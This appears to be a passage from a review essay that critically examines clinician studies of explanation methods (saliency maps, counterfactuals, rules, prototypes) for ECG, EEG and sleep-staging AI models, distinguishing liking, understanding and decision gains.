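An explanation can show exactly what a network depended on and still be of no use to its reader. Clinicians may like an explanation, understand the model better because of it, or make better decisions with it, but papers often treat evidence for one of these outcomes as evidence for the others. Many researchers measure none of them. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites Salih and colleagues' review of explainability research in cardiology, in which only 11% of studies involved clinicians as experts and 43% did not assess the quality of their explanations.

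### What clinicians ask for

Hwang and colleagues interviewed ten sleep technicians before building their sleep-staging tool. Eight wanted explanations based on the EEG patterns in the scoring manual, so that they could check whether the network had found the right ones. The researchers then watched one technician score recordings over a month. The technician considered only whether spindles and K complexes were present, but for slow delta waves considered their share of the epoch, which must exceed 20% for stage N3, and for alpha waves how much they weakened between wakefulness and N1.

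A saliency map can mark a spindle, but not a proportion or a change, which depend on how parts of the signal compare. The tool therefore drew boxes around spindles and K complexes, showed delta waves as blocks that a technician could count, and plotted the strength of alpha activity over time. It also highlighted stretches with high gradients. The technician still had to make the comparisons, and none of the displays linked an epoch to an earlier one.

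Pinto, Batista and colleagues (2023), in *The goal of explaining black boxes in EEG seizure prediction*, interviewed ten data scientists and ten clinicians about three seizure predictors, ranging in complexity from a logistic regression to a group of convolutional networks. The interviewees found plots of a model's output over time the most intuitive explanation. One plot showed a patient's false alarms recurring at the same times of day. Clinicians saw no pattern in the stretches of EEG that LIME marked. Counterfactuals did not help either, because patients cannot change their brain activity on request. No clinician objected to the less transparent models.

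Even the best of these predictors caught only 17% of seizures on average and beat chance in just 7 of 40 patients. Doctors also don't know what an EEG should look like several minutes before a seizure, so they had little to check an explanation against. Pinto and colleagues conclude that explanations are more useful here for improving the system than for justifying its decisions. In one case, clinicians distrusted a model that relied heavily on gamma waves, which scalp electrodes capture poorly. The researchers tested whether the model was detecting muscle jerks by retraining it on one frequency band at a time, and rejected the idea because most bands gave similar results.

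### Ratings and preferences

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), Brown, Oguss and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians to compare three types of explanation for an LSTM's predictions. The LSTM used a hospital patient's measurements over time to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Integrated Gradients scored each measurement at each time. CoMTE, a counterfactual method, replaced some of the patient's variables with another patient's until the predicted risk fell below a threshold. Anchors, a rule-based method, listed conditions that were together enough to keep the risk above that threshold.

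Each participant saw all three types of explanation for five synthetic cases and rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). Participants also ranked the five most important features before seeing the explanations and could change the ranking after each one.

| Average per explanation | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
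| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features moved in the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

*(The statements are paraphrases.)*

Attributions came first on every measure, and Brown and colleagues recommend them as the main type of explanation. The lead was small, though, and the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant when participants rated each type in general at the end.

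The study measured well whether participants liked the explanations, but it provides little evidence about whether they understood the model or made better judgments. Participants reported that they understood the model better, but the study did not test whether they could predict its output for a changed case. Their new rankings show that the explanations influenced them, but there is no evidence that these rankings were better. Participants made no treatment decisions. They also never had to reject a wrong prediction, because an expert had confirmed that all five cases looked high-risk.

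*UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) applies a successor of CoMTE to ECGs. Given an abnormal ECG, the method finds similar normal recordings in the training data and swaps pieces of them into the ECG until the classifier labels it normal. This took about three pieces on average. Seven clinicians saw the original and altered traces together and rated how much the explanation made the diagnostic criteria more apparent, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful). Their average rating was 3.69.

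This is a favourable result, but the clinicians did not rate any other type of explanation for comparison. The paper gives the number of ECGs as 47 in one place and 60 in another. One of the nine clinicians thanked in the acknowledgements for taking part is also a co-author.

Sinus bradycardia, a regular but slow heartbeat, had the lowest average, 3.11. In two of the examples that most raters found misleading, the altered ECG still had a rate of about 50 beats a minute. Sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat, had the second-highest average, 3.89. Both diagnoses depend equally on the spacing of beats, so that dependence alone doesn't explain the low average for the bradycardia counterfactuals.

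The bradycardia examples also show why a clinician's rating is a poor measure of faithfulness. The clinicians objected that 50 beats a minute is not normal, but the classifier had labelled the altered trace as normal. So the explanation described the classifier accurately, and may have exposed a fault in the classifier or its training labels.

Ratings of ECG saliency maps have been lukewarm. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) cites a usability study in which maps for detecting heart attacks received an average usefulness rating of about 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. According to the review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, clinicians mostly take such maps as reassurance and rarely change a patient's management because of them.

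### Understanding the model

Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) found that a saliency map can lower confidence in a model (*Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*). They trained a network that predicted a patient's sex from a ten-second ECG with 74% accuracy, and made Grad-CAM heat maps of its predictions. Two physicians examined a sample, including the 15 normal ECGs for which the network's predictions had the highest confidence.

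Neither physician could find a feature of the waveform that consistently matched the highlighted areas. They expected the network to react to the same part of every QRS complex, but in most maps the highlights did not repeat from beat to beat. They ended up trusting the network less. They also noticed that maps for women were mostly dark, and suggested that the network had learned male patterns and classified an ECG as female when it found none. If so, the maps for women were dark because there was no pattern to highlight.

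Doctors cannot normally tell a patient's sex from an ECG, so the physicians had no known criterion to look for. Neither was described as a cardiologist. It is unclear whether their loss of confidence was justified. Storås and colleagues suspect that the explanation method was more at fault than the network. If so, a bad map made a reasonable network look worse than it was.

Knowing when a model will fail is a better sign of understanding. One technician in the study by Hwang and colleagues noticed from the markings that the network treated sweat artefacts as delta waves, and began to check its N3 predictions more carefully. Explanations should bring this kind of benefit, but one technician's experience is only anecdotal evidence.

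### Decisions

Hwang and colleagues also measured whether explanations improved sleep scoring. Nine technicians scored the same recordings twice, once with the network's predictions and explanations and once under a comparison condition. The table shows the P values they reported and the technicians' macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 score over the sleep stages, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Comparison condition | Technicians and recordings | Score in comparison condition | Score with predictions and explanations | P |
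|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | all | 60.22 | 61.31 | 0.09 |
| Predictions only | four with under five years' experience | 56.75 | 60.59 | 0.05 |
| Predictions only | all, isolated epochs | 46.55 | 50.28 | 0.03 |
| No AI | all | 43.23 | 68.04 | 0.004 |

The predictions seem to account for most of the improvement. Technicians scored about 25 points higher with the full tool than with no AI, but only one point higher than with predictions alone. The two comparisons used different recordings, so one cannot simply subtract one gain from the other. The evidence for the smaller gains is also weaker than it looks, because the reported test statistics match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give P values of about 0.10 for the novices and 0.05 for the isolated epochs.

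Explanations helped technicians with isolated epochs, where they had no neighbouring epochs to consult. This suggests that the explanations helped them recognise patterns inside an epoch. That is useful, but it does not address temporal dependencies, such as when an earlier spindle determines the stage of a quiet epoch.

The network was wrong on 121 of 392 epochs, and technicians detected these errors about equally often with and without explanations. They changed about 16% of them to the right stage in both conditions. One possible reason is that the tool displayed only the patterns relevant to the predicted stage, so when the prediction was wrong, technicians didn't see the evidence for the right stage.

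One study supports built-in explanations. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built a network that classifies a 50-second EEG by its similarity to 45 prototypes, which are real recordings from the training data. Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, sorted 100 EEGs into six classes in two sessions two weeks apart, one with the network's help and one without. Their average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and every participant did better with help. Practice explains little of the gain, which was 27 percentage points for the five people who had help in the second session and 20 for the three who had it in the first.

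However, the help consisted of a matching prototype and a chart of the predicted class probabilities, and no group saw the chart alone. The gain of 24 points is close to the 25 that Hwang and colleagues found for predictions and explanations together. Most of that 25-point gain probably came from the predictions. One participant wrote that it was "useful to have the probabilities", and another that the AI struggled most with finding comparable EEGs. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians must still infer how much properties such as the distance between peaks affect the similarity score. The score can therefore hide a relation that matters to the diagnosis.

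Some studies deliberately exclude cases that the models misclassified. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), seven medical students judged the ECG explanations of two prototype models, but only for recordings that both models had classified correctly. This separates the quality of the explanations from the accuracy of the models, but it cannot show whether an explanation would help someone reject a wrong diagnosis.

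### TIC-XNet's built-in evidence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TIC-XNet*, compare built-in and post-hoc explanations more directly, though without clinicians. Their network detects tics in children from video, heart rate and skin conductance. It divides a 20-second window into time steps and computes a vector $Z_t$ for each one. The tic probability $\hat y$ and the evidence score $a_t$ both come from these vectors:

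$$\hat y=\sigma\big(W\bar Z+c\big),\qquad a_t=w^\top Z_t+b$$

Here $\bar Z$ pools the vectors over the window, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The comparison model had the same basic architecture, but Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM produced its explanations after the prediction.

| Measure | TIC-XNet | Post-hoc baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in tic probability with the top 10% of evidence masked | 0.52 | 0.38 |
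| Fall with the top 50% masked | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Average distance between evidence peak and tic onset | 42 ms | 68 ms |
| Peaks within 100 ms of onset | 89.7% | 73.4% |

A second table in the paper gives the last figure for TIC-XNet as 86.9%, still well above the baseline. TIC-XNet also detected tics slightly better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.915 against 0.902.

The evidence is less built into the network than Li, Wang and colleagues suggest. In their equations, the probability depends on the weights $W$ and the evidence on a separate set, $w$, so the network does not use the evidence scores to reach its decision. SEA-Net, by contrast, averages the scores it displays. The comparison also involves two separately trained networks, and applying Integrated Gradients to TIC-XNet would have been a fairer test. An average fall of 0.95 is possible only if the predictions were already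 nearly certain, so the masking test provides little information about doubtful cases, where clinicians would most want an explanation.

Closeness to the onset is useful if a doctor wants to find a tic in a long recording, but it does not measure faithfulness, since a network could recognise a tic from what happens later in the movement. Li, Wang and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the explanations improve clinicians' trust or speed up their reviews.

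### Explanations that name a relation

No clinician in these studies saw a memory trace, a score for a pair of segments, or a statement that one segment mattered because of another. The rules in the study by Brown and colleagues came closest. One rule required lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours and high values for heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen supply at 25.8 hours. It combined measurements from two times but did not compare them or indicate that their order mattered.

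Such rules can express joint conditions, which saliency maps cannot. The four-segment models $F=\tfrac12(x_1x_2+x_3x_4)$ and $G=\tfrac12(x_1x_3+x_2x_4)$ had identical maps, but the rule "segments 1 and 2 are present" guarantees an output of at least 1/2 only for $F$. $G$ needs a pair such as 1 and 3. Clinicians nevertheless preferred attributions over rules. This may mean that they don't value joint conditions, or only that the five cases could be understood one measurement at a time.

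Critics of saliency maps are mathematically correct that a map cannot express a relation, but nobody has shown that this omission harms a diagnosis. Those who want to repair the maps have improved scores on removal tests, but have not shown that clinicians notice the difference. The interviews suggest that naming the evidence, as GRAIL does with the waves of a heartbeat, may matter more to users than a modest gain in faithfulness. Advocates of built-in explanation can cite the large gain in accuracy that Barnett and colleagues found, but they cannot attribute it to the explanations, and the study used prototypes rather than a memory.

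Bhardwaj and colleagues call for randomised studies that compare clinicians who see only an AI's predictions with clinicians who also see explanations, and that measure accuracy, confidence and how often clinicians override errors. Heart block would suit such a study. Cardiologists could classify ECG strips as Mobitz type I or II after seeing the prediction alone, the prediction with a saliency map, or the prediction with a trace of which beats the network had compared. Some of the predictions would be wrong. A fourth group could receive traces taken from other patients' strips. If that group did as well as the group with the real traces, the benefit would not come from the traces' content.
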